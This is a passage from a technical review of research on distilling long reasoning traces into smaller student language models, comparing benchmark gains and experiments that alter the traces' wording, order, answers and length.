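The same paper introduced budget forcing. When the student produces the marker that ends its trace, the software replaces the marker with the word "Wait", which makes the student continue. Repeating this raised the AIME 2024 score to 56.7%, a gain of two problems. Making the student continue without adding a word did not improve the AIME score and lowered the MATH-500 score by nearly three points.

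Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, trained the same base model on 817 examples and reported larger improvements: from 16.5% to 57.1% on AIME 2024, from 79.4% to 94.8% on MATH-500 and from 48.0% to 66.7% on GPQA-Diamond. Selecting those examples took more work than their small number suggests. The team started with tens of millions of problems, used R1 and other strong models to find the hardest, and then studied and ranked the solutions. Their headline figure, an average improvement of 40.5 points across ten benchmarks, compares LIMO with a student that had become worse than the base model after training on other data. Compared with the base model itself, the average improvement is 22.9 points.

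Muennighoff and colleagues measured that base model at 26.7% on thirty AIME problems, while Ye and colleagues measured it at 16.5% on the same problems. Muennighoff's team let the model answer each problem once, always taking the most probable token, whereas Ye's team averaged 16 attempts with some randomness. About ten points of the apparent advantage of LIMO's training therefore come from its lower starting score.

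### OpenThoughts and DASD

Smaller student models have needed far more traces. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 experiments to find out which data choices matter. In each experiment, they changed one step of the data recipe, produced 31,600 examples and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them.

The source of the questions greatly affected the student's scores, with the average on programming benchmarks ranging from 7.0% with one source to 27.5% with another. Mixing many sources for variety did worse than using the best one or two. Scores improved when the team selected questions that a language model had labelled difficult or that drew long responses. They also improved when the team asked the teacher for many solutions to each question, which let the team enlarge a training set at least sixteenfold.

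Two findings go against common practice. None of the methods the team tried for removing wrong answers significantly improved the student. And QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen group, was a better teacher than R1 although it scored lower on the target benchmarks. The second result fits the theoretical prediction that a small student can learn more from a weaker teacher whose behaviour it can represent. But QwQ also belongs to the same model family as the student, which might have helped for other reasons.

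The final student, OpenThinker3-7B, trained on 1.2 million examples. It scored 53.3% on AIME 2025, where its base model had scored 8.0%.

By January 2026, a student with 4 billion parameters could score much higher. *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on 448,000 responses, nearly all written entirely by OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. The resulting model, DASD-4B-Thinking, scored 83.3% on AIME 2025, about ten points above the score Alibaba reported for Qwen3-32B.

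For its training text, the team first had the teacher write 105,000 responses at a low temperature, a setting that makes a model favour its most probable tokens, and then 330,000 at a higher one. In a smaller trial with 50,000 mathematics problems, the student's loss stayed higher on the high-temperature text, which was more varied and harder to predict. Yet the student scored 76.1% on AIME 2025 after training on that text and 71.9% after training on the low-temperature text, so a low training loss can simply mean that the text was easy to copy.

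Yan and colleagues also had a partly trained student attempt 50,000 of its training problems again, and stopped it whenever its response reached one and a half times the length of the teacher's. It hit that limit on about 15,000 problems. In an earlier trial, overrunning was worse where the teacher's response was long, as the theory of compounding errors predicts. The team had the teacher rewrite the later part of these overlong solutions, then trained the student on the 12,700 that passed the team's quality filters. This last stage added less than one point on every benchmark.

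The next table puts the four before-and-after comparisons together.

| Student | Parameters | Examples | AIME, before and after | GPQA-Diamond, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1, without forcing | 32B | 1,000 | 26.7 → 50.0 (2024) | 49.0 → 56.6 |
| LIMO | 32B | 817 | 16.5 → 57.1 (2024) | 48.0 → 66.7 |
| OpenThinker3 | 7B | 1.2 million | 8.0 → 53.3 (2025) | 24.6 → 53.7 |
| DASD-4B-Thinking | 4B | 448,000 | 47.4 → 83.3 (2025) | 62.5 → 68.4 |

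Each team ran its own evaluation, so scores are more comparable within a row than between rows. For instance, DeepSeek reported 49.1% on GPQA-Diamond for its 7-billion-parameter student, while Guha and colleagues measured the same model at 33.2%.

### What changed after 2023

A change from crowd workers' subjective ratings to objective scoring can't explain the reversal, because the 2023 student models failed to improve on MMLU, HumanEval and Natural Questions, which have fixed answers.

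The amount of text can't explain the difference either. Models trained on R1's traces had far more text than those trained on ChatGPT's outputs, but s1's 1,000 traces came to only 4.7 million tokens. Even counted five times, once for each training pass, that is less than a sixth of the 150 million tokens that did not improve LLaMA's benchmark scores.

Checking the teacher's answers seems to have mattered little. Muennighoff and colleagues graded only 53.6% of s1's traces as reaching the right answer, yet the student gained 23 points on AIME 2024. The filters that Yan and colleagues list for DASD remove responses that are too long, repetitive or badly structured, but none compares the answer with a known solution. These results and the OpenThoughts result suggest that a student can learn a good deal from a trace with a wrong answer. Two explanations fit the scores. Much of a failed attempt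 at a hard problem may consist of sound steps, or the student may be learning mostly how to approach a problem.

The evidence that the base model matters is much stronger. Ye and colleagues trained Qwen1.5-32B-Chat on the same 817 examples. It has the same size and architecture as LIMO's base model, which is newer and which Alibaba trained on better data, especially in mathematics and code. After training on the examples, the older model scored 10.0% on AIME 2024 and LIMO scored 57.1%. The older model therefore gained at most 10 points, while the newer one gained 40.

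One weakness of this comparison is that the newer model came out longer after the 2024 contest, so its original training data was more likely to include those problems. But a difference in leakage is unlikely to explain a gap of 47 points, particularly as LIMO later did well on problems that could not have been in either model's training data.

The student's size also seems to matter. Guha and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter student trained on Bespoke-Stratos, a set of 17,000 R1 traces. It scored 14.3% on AIME 2024, no better than its base model's 15.0%. A 32-billion-parameter student from the same project, also trained on 17,000 examples, scored 63.3%. The claim that a thousand examples are enough holds, if at all, only for large, well-prepared base models.

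A strong base model wasn't enough either. Ye and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 100,000 examples from NuminaMath, a collection of competition problems with ordinary worked solutions, and its AIME 2024 score fell from 16.5% to 6.5%. When they trained it instead on 114,000 examples with R1's long traces, the score rose to 50.2%. The older base model had done badly even with LIMO's long solutions, so the large gains appeared only when a strong base model was trained on long traces.

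The problems in NuminaMath differ from those in the R1 set, so it is not certain that the traces caused the difference in scores. A smaller experiment in the same paper partly addresses this. The researchers sorted solutions to the same 500 problems into five levels of quality, from bare lists of steps to well-organised explanations that include self-checking. Students trained on the best level scored about 15 points higher on AIME 2024 than students trained on the worst. The better solutions contained more explanation and more checking, and the students trained on them wrote longer responses, so the experiment doesn't show which of these features raised the scores.

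The subject matter also changed. Gudibande and colleagues' broad training set ranged from brainstorming to code, and Natural Questions tests recall of facts, whereas competition mathematics requires relatively few facts. Students have gained less on the newer tests that depend on knowledge. DASD's score on GPQA-Diamond rose by 5 points in the first stage of training. Over the rest of training it rose by less than 1 point, while the model's AIME 2025 score rose by another 9 points. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions in many fields, OpenThinker3 scored 10.2% and its base model 12.7%. None of the seven other reasoning models in that comparison beat 12.7% either, though scores this low on a multiple-choice test may be mostly guesswork.

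Training on long traces can make a student model worse at some tasks. In Ye and colleagues' evaluation, the 114,000 R1 examples tripled the base model's AIME score but lowered its GPQA-Diamond score from 48.0% to 42.9% and its score on a set of elementary problems in Chinese from 56.7% to 39.0%. LIMO's own examples raised its scores on all ten benchmarks.

But the change of subject explains only part of the reversal. Models trained to imitate ChatGPT did not improve at programming, yet R1-style training raised LiveCodeBench scores from 16.3% to 51.7% for OpenThinker3 and, on a later edition of the benchmark, from 35.1% to 67.5% for DASD.

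The 2023 result therefore still holds for the models and data tested. Gudibande and colleagues were right that the base model largely limits what imitation can achieve, and their conclusion allowed that imitation could be useful when the base model was strong. They did not foresee how much such a model could gain from a few million well-chosen tokens.

### Problems published after training

These results would mean less if the students had already seen the test problems. AIME 2024 is a weak check for this because its problems were online for months before most of these base models came out. AIME 2025 took place in February 2025, after DeepSeek released its students and Muennighoff and colleagues released s1. Muennighoff and colleagues list scores on both contests in a later appendix.

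| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| R1 (the teacher) | 79.8 | 70.0 |
| R1's student, Llama 70B | 57.1 | 56.3 |
| R1's student, Qwen 32B | 58.3 | 49.6 |
| R1's student, Qwen 14B | 61.7 | 48.0 |
| LIMO | 56.3 | 44.6 |
| s1, without forcing | 50.0 | 26.7 |
| s1.1, without forcing | 56.7 | 50.0 |

Every model did worse on the newer problems, although most of the students still solved close to half of them. The 2024 scores for R1's students are well below the ones DeepSeek published. The 32-billion-parameter model's score is 58.3% in this table and 72.6% in DeepSeek's results. Comparing DeepSeek's 2024 score with this table's 2025 score would therefore suggest a drop of 23 points, but the drop within this table is 9 points.

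Leaked problems may explain some of the decline, but so may chance. Each contest has only thirty problems, so the score of a model that solves about half of them can easily shift by 13 points from one year to the next, depending on which problems are chosen. The 2025 contest may also have been harder for language models. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B-Instruct, DASD's base model, scored 62.5% on AIME 2024, 45.8% on AIME 2025 and 55.0% on AIME 2026 before any further training. It did better on the 2026 problems, which it can't have seen, than on the 2025 problems, which were public before its release.

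The drop for s1, which was trained on Gemini's traces, is large enough to be worrying. A week after releasing s1, the team had R1 write new traces for the same 1,000 questions and trained a second student, s1.1, on them. It scored 50.0% on AIME 2025, compared with 26.7% for s1. Both students used the same questions and base model, so s1's poor result probably has more to do with Gemini's traces than with leaked problems. The appendix doesn't give an AIME 2025 score for the base model, so it doesn't show how much either student gained on the new contest.

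OpenThinker3 provides the cleanest before-and-after comparison on new problems. Guha and colleagues held out four benchmarks until they had chosen their training recipe. Two were mathematics contests from February 2025, months after the base model's release. The student rose from 8.0% to 53.3% on AIME 2025 and from 2.0% to 42.7% on the Harvard–MIT tournament. The team finished the training dataset after the contests, so it could have included some of their questions, but the team removed any that closely resembled the tests. Gains of more than 40 points on both contests are hard to attribute to any contest questions that remained.

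DASD's AIME 2025 score is weaker evidence of this kind because its teacher and base model both came out in the summer of 2025, after the contest. Yan and colleagues published their results before the 2026 contest, so they could not include a score on it.

Tests in another language also guard against memorised wording. LIMO's training set contained no problems in Chinese, yet the model's score on China's 2024 high-school mathematics league rose from 27.3% to 75.4%. Copying English phrases wouldn't by itself explain that gain, although the habit of working at length could carry over to Chinese.

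### What the scores leave open

A higher score on new problems rules out some of the simplest explanations, such as the student having learned only to write lists or sound confident. It doesn't show whether the student acquired a skill or began to use one it already had.

Muennighoff and colleagues favour the second explanation, supposing that the base model saw a large amount of reasoning in its original training and that 1,000 examples merely activate it. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) states more firmly that the success of such a small set reveals that the ability was already there. An experiment by Ye and colleagues also supports this explanation. They trained a student on R1's solutions to 500 of the easiest problems in the MATH collection, and it scored about 35% on AIME 2024, double the base model's score. Easy problems can't have taught it much competition mathematics, so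 it probably learned to apply what it already knew for longer and more carefully.

If imitation only made a model more reliable on problems it could already solve, the base model should be able to solve the same problems given enough attempts. Muennighoff and colleagues found that the base model couldn't catch up with s1 even with majority voting over 64 attempts, but a right answer that turns up only a few times in 64 loses the vote. Pass@k is more informative because it counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is right. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, DASD's base model solves 70.0% of the AIME 2025 problems at least once in eight attempts, while DASD solves 83.3% in an average single attempt. DASD's gain must therefore go beyond greater reliability on problems that its base model solves in eight attempts. With 64 or more attempts, though,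 the base model could still solve most of the problems that DASD does.

The "before" score can also understate a model's reasoning ability. OpenThinker3's base model scored 24.6% on GPQA-Diamond, where guessing earns 25%. A model may score at that level because it can't do the science or because it doesn't give its answer in the form the evaluation expects, and training on 1.2 million well-formatted examples would fix either problem.

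The starting models have also been shaped by imitation. DeepSeek found many answers from OpenAI's models in the web pages it used to train R1's base model, and other companies' base models from the same period may have been trained on similar text. Yan and colleagues note that Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models partly by on-policy distillation. A comparison that starts from such a model measures only the effect of the latest round of imitation.

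Finally, a score depends only on the student's answers, not on how it reached them. Muennighoff and colleagues include among their successful examples an AIME problem about a game in which two players take turns removing 1 or 4 tokens from a pile. In their shortened version of the trace, s1 lists the first ten losing positions, observes that the gaps between them alternate between 2 and 3, and extends the pattern up to 2,024 to get the correct answer, 809. The pattern does hold, and a short argument would prove it, but a student that always extended a pattern after ten cases would get the same score on this problem as one that could explain why the pattern continued.

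The same is true of the checks that students write. Ye and colleagues quote a passage as an example of LIMO's self-reflection. In it, the model correctly states that 24 minutes is 0.4 hours, writes "Wait, no", divides 24 by 60 and gets 0.4 again. The division may have resolved real uncertainty, or the model may have written "Wait" because the word appears so often at such points in its training text. The final answer and the score would be the same either way.

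## Experiments that change the traces to find what students learn from them

Researchers test which properties of the teacher's traces a student learns from by changing one property and training the same student again on the same problems. If the student scores as well as it did after training on the original traces, it probably didn't need that property.

Researchers also need the base model's score to tell whether the altered traces harmed the student. If a student trained on scrambled traces scores below its base model, the training harmed it, so the gap between it and a student trained on the original traces no longer measures how much the original order helped. It is also hard to change only one thing about a trace. Deleting the teacher's false starts makes the trace shorter, and asking another model to write in the teacher's style changes the mathematics too.

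### Three meanings of "style"

Several of these studies conclude that students learn "style", "format" or "structure", but they use these words for different things. R1's trace about the sum of square roots, for example, ends by checking the candidate answer *n* = 12: it calculates that 12⁴ + 289 = 21,025 and confirms that this is 145². An editor could alter this check in three ways:

- Replacing "let me check" with another phrase changes the **wording**.
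- Moving the check ahead of the calculation that produced 12 changes the **order of steps**.
- Deleting the check removes a **procedure**, something the teacher does to solve the problem. Backtracking and trying another method are also procedures.

A student model can copy wording without solving any of the problem. Ordering steps sensibly requires tracking which results depend on which, and carrying out a check requires calculating something.

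*Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) shows how easily these meanings of "style" are confused. It alters the style of a teacher's traces to make them less useful for training a student. Its "jargon" prompt tells the teacher to replace everyday words with arcane synonyms. Its "dead-end" prompt tells the teacher to reach a specific wrong answer by a wrong method, retract it and start again. The paper calls both changes stylistic, although the first mainly affects wording and the second adds a procedure.

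### Evidence that students copy a format

Lippmann and Yang (2025), in *Style over Substance*, tried to reproduce the benefit of R1's traces without using R1. They searched 16,710 of its successful traces for phrases that mark a turn in the reasoning, such as "Wait", "Let me check" and "What if", and found about 94 per trace. They then wrote a prompt describing these phrases and four stages of problem-solving, and had GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model, solve problems that way.

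This produced 18,242 traces with correct final answers. They averaged 2,101 tokens, compared with 2,521 for an equally large set from R1, and contained almost as many of the phrases. Lippmann and Yang trained three students on each set, on a version of GPT-4o's traces with wrong final answers, and on questions and answers alone. Each cell below gives the percentage scores on MATH-500 and AIME 2024.

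| Training text | Llama, 3B | Ministral, 8B | Qwen2.5, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 36.4 / 6.7 | 52.8 / 10.0 | 76.8 / 16.7 |
| Answers only | 40.6 / 6.7 | 56.2 / 13.3 | 78.8 / 20.0 |
| GPT-4o's traces, wrong answers | 48.2 / 10.0 | 62.8 / 20.0 | 80.2 / 26.7 |
| GPT-4o's traces | 64.2 / 16.7 | 77.0 / 33.3 | 83.4 / 46.7 |
| R1's traces | 68.4 / 23.3 | 78.2 / 33.3 | 89.0 / 53.3 |

On MATH-500, GPT-4o's traces gave the two smaller students most of the improvement that R1's traces did, and gave the largest student about half. Lippmann and Yang conclude that distilled reasoning relies significantly on surface patterns.

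However, their prompt also told GPT-4o to weigh alternative approaches, test intermediate results and backtrack as much as possible, so the traces imitated R1's procedures as well as its wording, and they contained real mathematics. Counting phrases doesn't separate the wording from the procedures, particularly as the most frequent category included words such as "Therefore", which appear in most worked solutions. The study did not train a student on GPT-4o's ordinary solutions to the same problems, a comparison that would have shown how much the prompt added.

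One result suggests that the students learned a way of working more than new mathematics. With the same prompt, GPT-4o solved 5 of the 30 AIME problems, while the largest student trained on its traces solved 14. The student could hardly have learned from GPT-4o how to solve problems that GPT-4o couldn't, so its base model must already have had much of the knowledge it needed. After training, all of the students wrote much longer responses.

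Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Reasoning*, made a similar argument from much less data. For each of five mathematics benchmarks, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes on ten solutions to similar problems. The teacher was a version of the same model that Alibaba had tuned to follow instructions. They then altered the ten solutions in several ways.

| The ten training examples | Average score (%) |
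|---|---|
| None (base model) | 37.8 |
| Correct solutions | 64.0 |
| Solutions with incorrect answers | 62.6 |
| Steps out of order | 52.4 |
| Garbled characters added | 51.6 |
| Reasoning that doesn't match the answer | 46.7 |
| Answers only | 8.3 |

Yang and colleagues attribute the gain of 26 points to format, meaning solutions set out step by step, because ten examples can't teach much mathematics. Using up to 2,500 examples from each source gave no further improvement. The format only helped models that could already do the mathematics. The same treatment barely raised the averages of DeepSeek-Math-7B (from 9.9% to 10.2%) and Mistral-7B (from 3.7% to 3.9%).

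But putting the steps out of order removed almost half of the gain from correct solutions, and mismatching the reasoning and the answer removed about two-thirds, although both kinds of example still looked like step-by-step solutions. The solutions were also short and conventional, with no self-correction, so these results may not apply to long traces.

### Changing the words and the order

In a larger experiment with long traces, changing the order of steps did far more harm than removing the characteristic phrases. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 correct traces from the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview, and then on altered versions. To change the order, they had another model split each trace wherever the reasoning changed direction, for example to backtrack or check a result, so a "step" was a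 whole stretch of reasoning, not a single line of algebra. Each trace was followed by a clean write-up of the solution, which the reordering left intact.

The scores below are averages over MATH-500, AIME 2024 and two other competition benchmarks. The paper's table gives the base model's average as 56.7, but the model's four scores average 54.2.

| Change to the traces | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
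| No training (base model) | 54.2 |
| None | 66.3 |
| All reasoning keywords removed | 63.0 |
| Traces with wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All steps deleted | 49.5 |
| All steps replaced with steps from other traces | 44.5 |

The keywords included "wait", "but" and "let me think again". Removing 20% of them lowered the student's score by 4.0 points, removing 50% lowered it by 0.4, and removing all of them lowered it by 3.3. Since the loss did not grow steadily with the share removed, it may be mostly chance. The keywords evidently contributed little to the student's improvement.

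Shuffling the steps in the traces removed most of the gain while preserving nearly all of their surface form. The student trained on shuffled traces scored only 2 points above its base model, although it had thoroughly copied their style. Its responses were longer and contained more keywords than those of the student trained on the originals. More than 92% of them opened with a phrase such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider. The student also referred to cases and calculations that it had never introduced.

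This is strong evidence that wording and length are not enough. It is weaker evidence about how much a sensible order adds, because shuffled traces also train a student to continue with something unrelated to what came before, which would hurt any connected argument it later tries to make. The student trained on steps from other problems must have learned something harmful, because it scored almost 10 points below the base model.

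Wording still matters, because some phrasing is easier for a particular student to learn from. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Google's Gemma-2-27B paraphrase human-written solutions to competition problems without adding detail. A 2-billion-parameter Gemma student scored 20% on MATH-500 after training on the paraphrases, compared with 17% after training on the originals. A 9-billion-parameter student scored 37% with the paraphrases, 30% with the originals and 34% with Gemma-2-27B's own correct solutions.

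Chandra and colleagues think the paraphrases helped because they were closer to what the student would have written itself. But their measure of closeness improved only slightly, and the paraphrases may also have helped by making steps clearer. *The Quality-Utility Paradox*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that small models learned less from a stronger model's polished solutions than from solutions they had written themselves. It suggests that the stronger model's style was harder to learn even when its logic was better. These results concern how well the text suits the student, so the word "wait" could still have little value in itself.

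### Solutions written towards a known answer

A trace with sound steps in a plausible order can still teach a student badly if the teacher knew the answer when writing it. Magister and colleagues gave their teacher the answers from the start, and other developers supply the answer when a teacher keeps failing a problem. In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how much this practice harms the student's learning.

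In one experiment, Qwen3-8B solved 935 mathematics problems under two conditions. In the first, it saw only the problem. In the second, it also saw the correct answer and was told to write reasoning that arrived at it. Only traces that ended correctly were kept, and Qwen3-8B was trained separately on each set, with the same 935 problems in both. On MATH-500, it scored 95.1% after training on traces written without the answer and 78.9% on those written with it, a difference of 16.2 points. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, the difference was 27.2 points.

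Qwen3-8B was both teacher and student here, and it scored 95.2% before training. Training on the good traces therefore produced no measurable gain on MATH-500, and the experiment measured only the damage done by the bad ones. But the damage also appeared when the teacher was a different model. After training on traces from an Nvidia model, Qwen3-8B scored 94.0% when the teacher hadn't seen the answers and 79.2% when it had. With traces from GLM-Z1-9B, the scores were 93.0% and 82.8%.

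Length did not explain the difference. Traces written with the answer in view were shorter. Lee and colleagues cut the other set to the same lengths but kept the final answers, and the student trained on the shortened traces still scored 95.0%.

The main problem was the instruction to reason towards the answer. When the teacher could see the answer but had to derive the result before stating it, the student scored 90.7%. With two more neutral instructions, it scored 93.7% and 94.3%. Under the original instruction, 47% of the traces stated the answer in their first fifth, compared with 27% of those written without it.

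To test whether these early statements caused the harm, Lee and colleagues trained a student only on the 438 traces that contained them. It scored 64.2%, compared with 94.0% for a student trained on answer-blind traces for the same problems. They then deleted the line that first gave the answer from each trace, typically about 300 characters or 1.4% of the text. A student trained on the edited traces scored 88.8%. Scores from this small set varied by several points between training runs, but the gain of almost 25 points is much larger than that variation.

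In a trace like this, the conclusion comes before the steps that should establish it. The teacher can write in that order because it already has the answer, but the student has to guess. After training, the student stated an answer early in 49% of its own MATH-500 traces, compared with 37% for the student trained on answer-blind traces. It gave no usable answer to 7.4% of the problems, compared with 0.4% for the other student.

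The damage was limited to tasks that require a derivation. On MATH-500, the loss increased with difficulty, from zero on the easiest problems to about 20 points on the hardest. Code-writing scores fell by 9 or 10 points, but Lee and colleagues found no clear difference on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and science. This pattern would be hard to explain if students copied only the look of reasoning.

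### Branching and convergent traces

Even among traces written without seeing the answer, some procedures may help students more than others. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (Li, Xi and colleagues, 2026) compared traces from R1-0528, an updated R1, with traces from gpt-oss-120b. Both teachers solved the same 500,000 or so mathematics problems, and every trace ended in the correct answer. The team trained four students on each teacher's traces and averaged their scores over five competition benchmarks.

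| Student | R1 traces (%) | gpt-oss traces (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.5 | 54.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.5 | 76.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.5 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.4 | 62.7 |

Every student did better with gpt-oss's traces than with R1's, although gpt-oss's were harder to imitate. Training loss levelled off at about 0.6 on gpt-oss's traces, compared with 0.2 to 0.3 on R1's. Longer training and a larger limit on response length did not close the gap.

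The researchers had another model label each step in the traces. In R1's traces, 33% of steps proposed a new idea and 62% continued the current one, compared with 23% and 75% in gpt-oss's traces. After proposing an idea, R1 proposed another in the next step 53% of the time, while gpt-oss did so 34% of the time. R1 often dropped an idea before working out where it led, and students trained on its traces did the same.

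Two teachers differ in many ways besides how often they branch, so the researchers also compared traces from R1 alone. They ranked the traces by the share of steps containing words such as "Perhaps", "Another" and "Alternatively". Qwen3-8B averaged 59.6% after training on the half with the fewest such steps and 56.2% after training on the half with the most. Training on all the traces gave 57.4%, so discarding the half that branched more improved the student's average.

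Shorter traces were not the reason, since discarding the longest 20% lowered the average to 54.5%. But the problems might explain part of the difference, because the two halves of the data contained different problems and R1 probably branches more on some problems than on others.

This filter selected traces by their wording, but Li, Cao and colleagues found that deleting similar words made little difference. The two findings are compatible if the words are a sign of what the teacher is doing. Deleting "Alternatively" leaves the abandoned idea in the trace, while discarding the whole trace removes both the word and the idea.

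The comparison does not show that backtracking is useless. Learning theory suggests that students benefit from seeing a teacher recover from an error, but an idea that the teacher drops after one line contains no error to recover from. Steps that verified a result or backtracked made up only about 5% of R1's traces and 3% of gpt-oss's, too few to explain the difference in branching. Neither this study nor Li, Cao and colleagues' compared real checks with empty ones that only repeated the previous line, which would be the clearest way to separate the effect of checking from the effect of its wording.

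### Shortened traces

If much of a long trace is redundant, a shorter version should teach nearly as much. Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026) tested this in *Compress-Distill* with about 283,000 correct traces from each of two teachers. They instructed two other models, Llama-3.3-70B and Ministral-14B, to rewrite each trace while preserving the essential steps, the key insights and the answer. The rewritten traces averaged 9% to 21% of the original length.

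The table shows the results for traces from the larger teacher, Qwen3.5-397B. The students were trained with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. The benchmarks covered mathematics, science, medicine and common sense, and most of the questions were multiple-choice.

| Student | Answers only (%) | Rewritten by Ministral (%) | Rewritten by Llama (%) | Full traces (%) |
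|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 0.8B | 39.0 | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.8 |
| Llama-3.1, 8B | 59.0 | 62.1 | 62.0 | 65.7 |
| Qwen3.5, 9B | 78.1 | 81.5 | 83.0 | 86.2 |

Every student scored highest when trained on full traces, with either teacher. The rewritten traces were only about a tenth as long, but they kept between about 40% and 85% of the full traces' advantage over answers alone. A student can evidently benefit from a long trace without its full length or conversational style.

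The remaining gap might come from the checks, false starts and calculations that the rewriting left out, or from the smaller amount of training text. Griot and colleagues gave each student one pass over its data, so students of rewritten traces trained on 12% to 30% as many tokens as students of the original traces.

To control for length, they also cut the original traces off at the length of Ministral's rewrites and kept the final answers. Llama-3.1-8B and the smallest student trained by LoRA did substantially worse with the cut traces than with the rewrites, while the two larger students did about equally well with either. Unlike a rewritten trace, a cut one may stop long before it reaches the answer, and the smaller students seem to have suffered more from the missing steps.

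A 2026 study of web agents, models that carry out tasks on websites, found that training on short fragments of reasoning could be worse than training on none. A student trained on full traces completed 41.5% of its tasks, compared with 33.6% when the traces were removed and 31.0% when each was cut to 500 characters. The difference between the last two is small, but it gives no sign that the opening of a trace, with its characteristic style, is useful without the rest.

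### What students learn from wrong traces

Students improve even when they are trained on traces with wrong answers. Of all the findings, this one seems to give the most support to the view that students learn from the surface form of the traces rather than from the mathematics. In Li, Cao and colleagues' experiment, wrong answers reduced the student's 12-point improvement by only 3.2 points. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, they reduced a 26-point improvement by 1.5 points.

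Chandra and colleagues had Gemma-2-27B attempt each training problem 64 times. When a problem had attempts with both correct and incorrect answers, they picked one of each. On GSM8K, the 2-billion-parameter student scored 40% after training on 594 attempts with wrong answers, 38% after training on 594 with right answers, and 29% after training on human-written solutions.

They then read a sample of ten attempts with wrong answers, six of which had only minor problems, and ten with right answers, four of which were fundamentally flawed. One of these four counts the ways to choose four courses from six, when English and at least one of algebra and geometry are compulsory. It correctly finds three programmes with both mathematics courses, but then counts programmes of that kind twice more as new cases. The total, 3 + 3 + 3 = 9, is correct only because three programmes happen to include algebra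 but not geometry, and three include geometry but not algebra.

Chandra and colleagues had the teacher write completely flawed solutions, with invented formulas and false lemmas, to separate the effects of wrong answers from those of wrong reasoning. They mixed these in increasing proportions with solutions that reached correct answers and trained the 2-billion-parameter student on each mixture. The last column shows the student's loss at the start of training, which is lower for text closer to what the student would generate.

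| Training solutions | MATH-500 (%) | Starting loss |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 17 | 0.86 |
| Teacher's, correct answers | 23 | 0.57 |
| Teacher's, wrong answers | 19 | 0.58 |
| 25% completely flawed | 18 | 0.55 |
| 50% completely flawed | 14 | 0.59 |
| 75% completely flawed | 12 | 0.58 |
| 100% completely flawed | 8 | 0.59 |

The base model scored 12%, or 17% with four worked examples in its prompt. The flawed solutions came from the same teacher as the correct ones and were about as familiar to the student. Yet the student did worse after training on them alone than with no training, so familiar wording did not make up for false mathematics. The ordinary wrong attempts helped because parts of them were correct.

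The smaller differences in this table deserve less weight. Chandra and colleagues report each student's best test score from any point in training, which favours lucky results. The 2-point advantage of wrong attempts over human solutions amounts to ten problems. The steady fall from 23% to 8% is much harder to attribute to luck.

A correct final answer also mattered more on a stricter task. In Countdown, an arithmetic game where the player combines given numbers to reach a target, three students scored 34% to 38% after training on correct attempts and 16% to 21% after training on incorrect ones.

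Random errors don't teach any particular mistake, unlike an invented formula, which is a consistent error that a student can learn. This would explain why replacing 70% of the digits with random ones lowered the student's score by only 4.3 points in Li, Cao and colleagues' experiment, which otherwise seems to conflict with the previous point. A replacement digit matches the original one time in ten, so about 37% of digits remain correct, while each of the nine wrong digits appears about 7% of the time. The correct digit is still the student's best prediction, and the student can still calculate if it usually writes its most probable digit. When every digit was random, all ten were equally likely, so there was nothing left to learn and the student's average fell to 2.7%.

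Lippmann and Yang kept GPT-4o's correct reasoning and had another model replace only the final answer with a similar wrong one. This lowered the 3-billion-parameter student's MATH-500 score from 64.2% to 48.2% and the 8-billion-parameter student's from 77.0% to 62.8%, erasing more than half of each student's gain. Yang and colleagues saw a similar loss when the reasoning didn't match the answer. Traces whose wrong answers followed from their steps did much less harm. Students apparently learn how an answer depends on the reasoning before it, and they learn this less well when the answers in the training text don't follow from the reasoning.

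The students were affected by whether a trace's formulas were real and whether its answer followed from its steps, which would not have mattered if they had copied only the look of the trace. Their gains from failed attempts are better explained by the sound steps and useful procedures in those attempts than by copying the look alone. Most of the students probably had the necessary mathematics already, so they may have learned from the traces to use it in a more connected way.

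## Experiments that vary the student, the length of training and the test subject

If traces mostly teach students to use mathematics they already know, a student that knows little mathematics should gain little from them. Researchers test this by training different students on the same traces. Small students often gain nothing and sometimes get worse. Long traces start to help somewhere between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and studies differ on the exact size partly because they train students for different lengths of time. The length of training also affects whether a student trained only on mathematics improves at science and programming.

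### Small students and long traces

*Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2025) trained ten students on solutions to the same 7,500 competition problems. In one comparison, the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview wrote long traces, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary model of the same size, wrote short solutions. In another, a 3-billion-parameter teacher and a 72-billion-parameter teacher both wrote ordinary solutions. The table gives average percentage scores on five mathematics benchmarks for the six Qwen2.5 students.

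| Student | Short solutions | Long traces | 3B teacher | 72B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 19.5 | 14.8 | 20.4 | 16.9 |
| 1.5B | 34.2 | 27.0 | 33.0 | 32.2 |
| 3B | 43.4 | 40.3 | 39.4 | 39.7 |
| 7B | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 | 48.9 |
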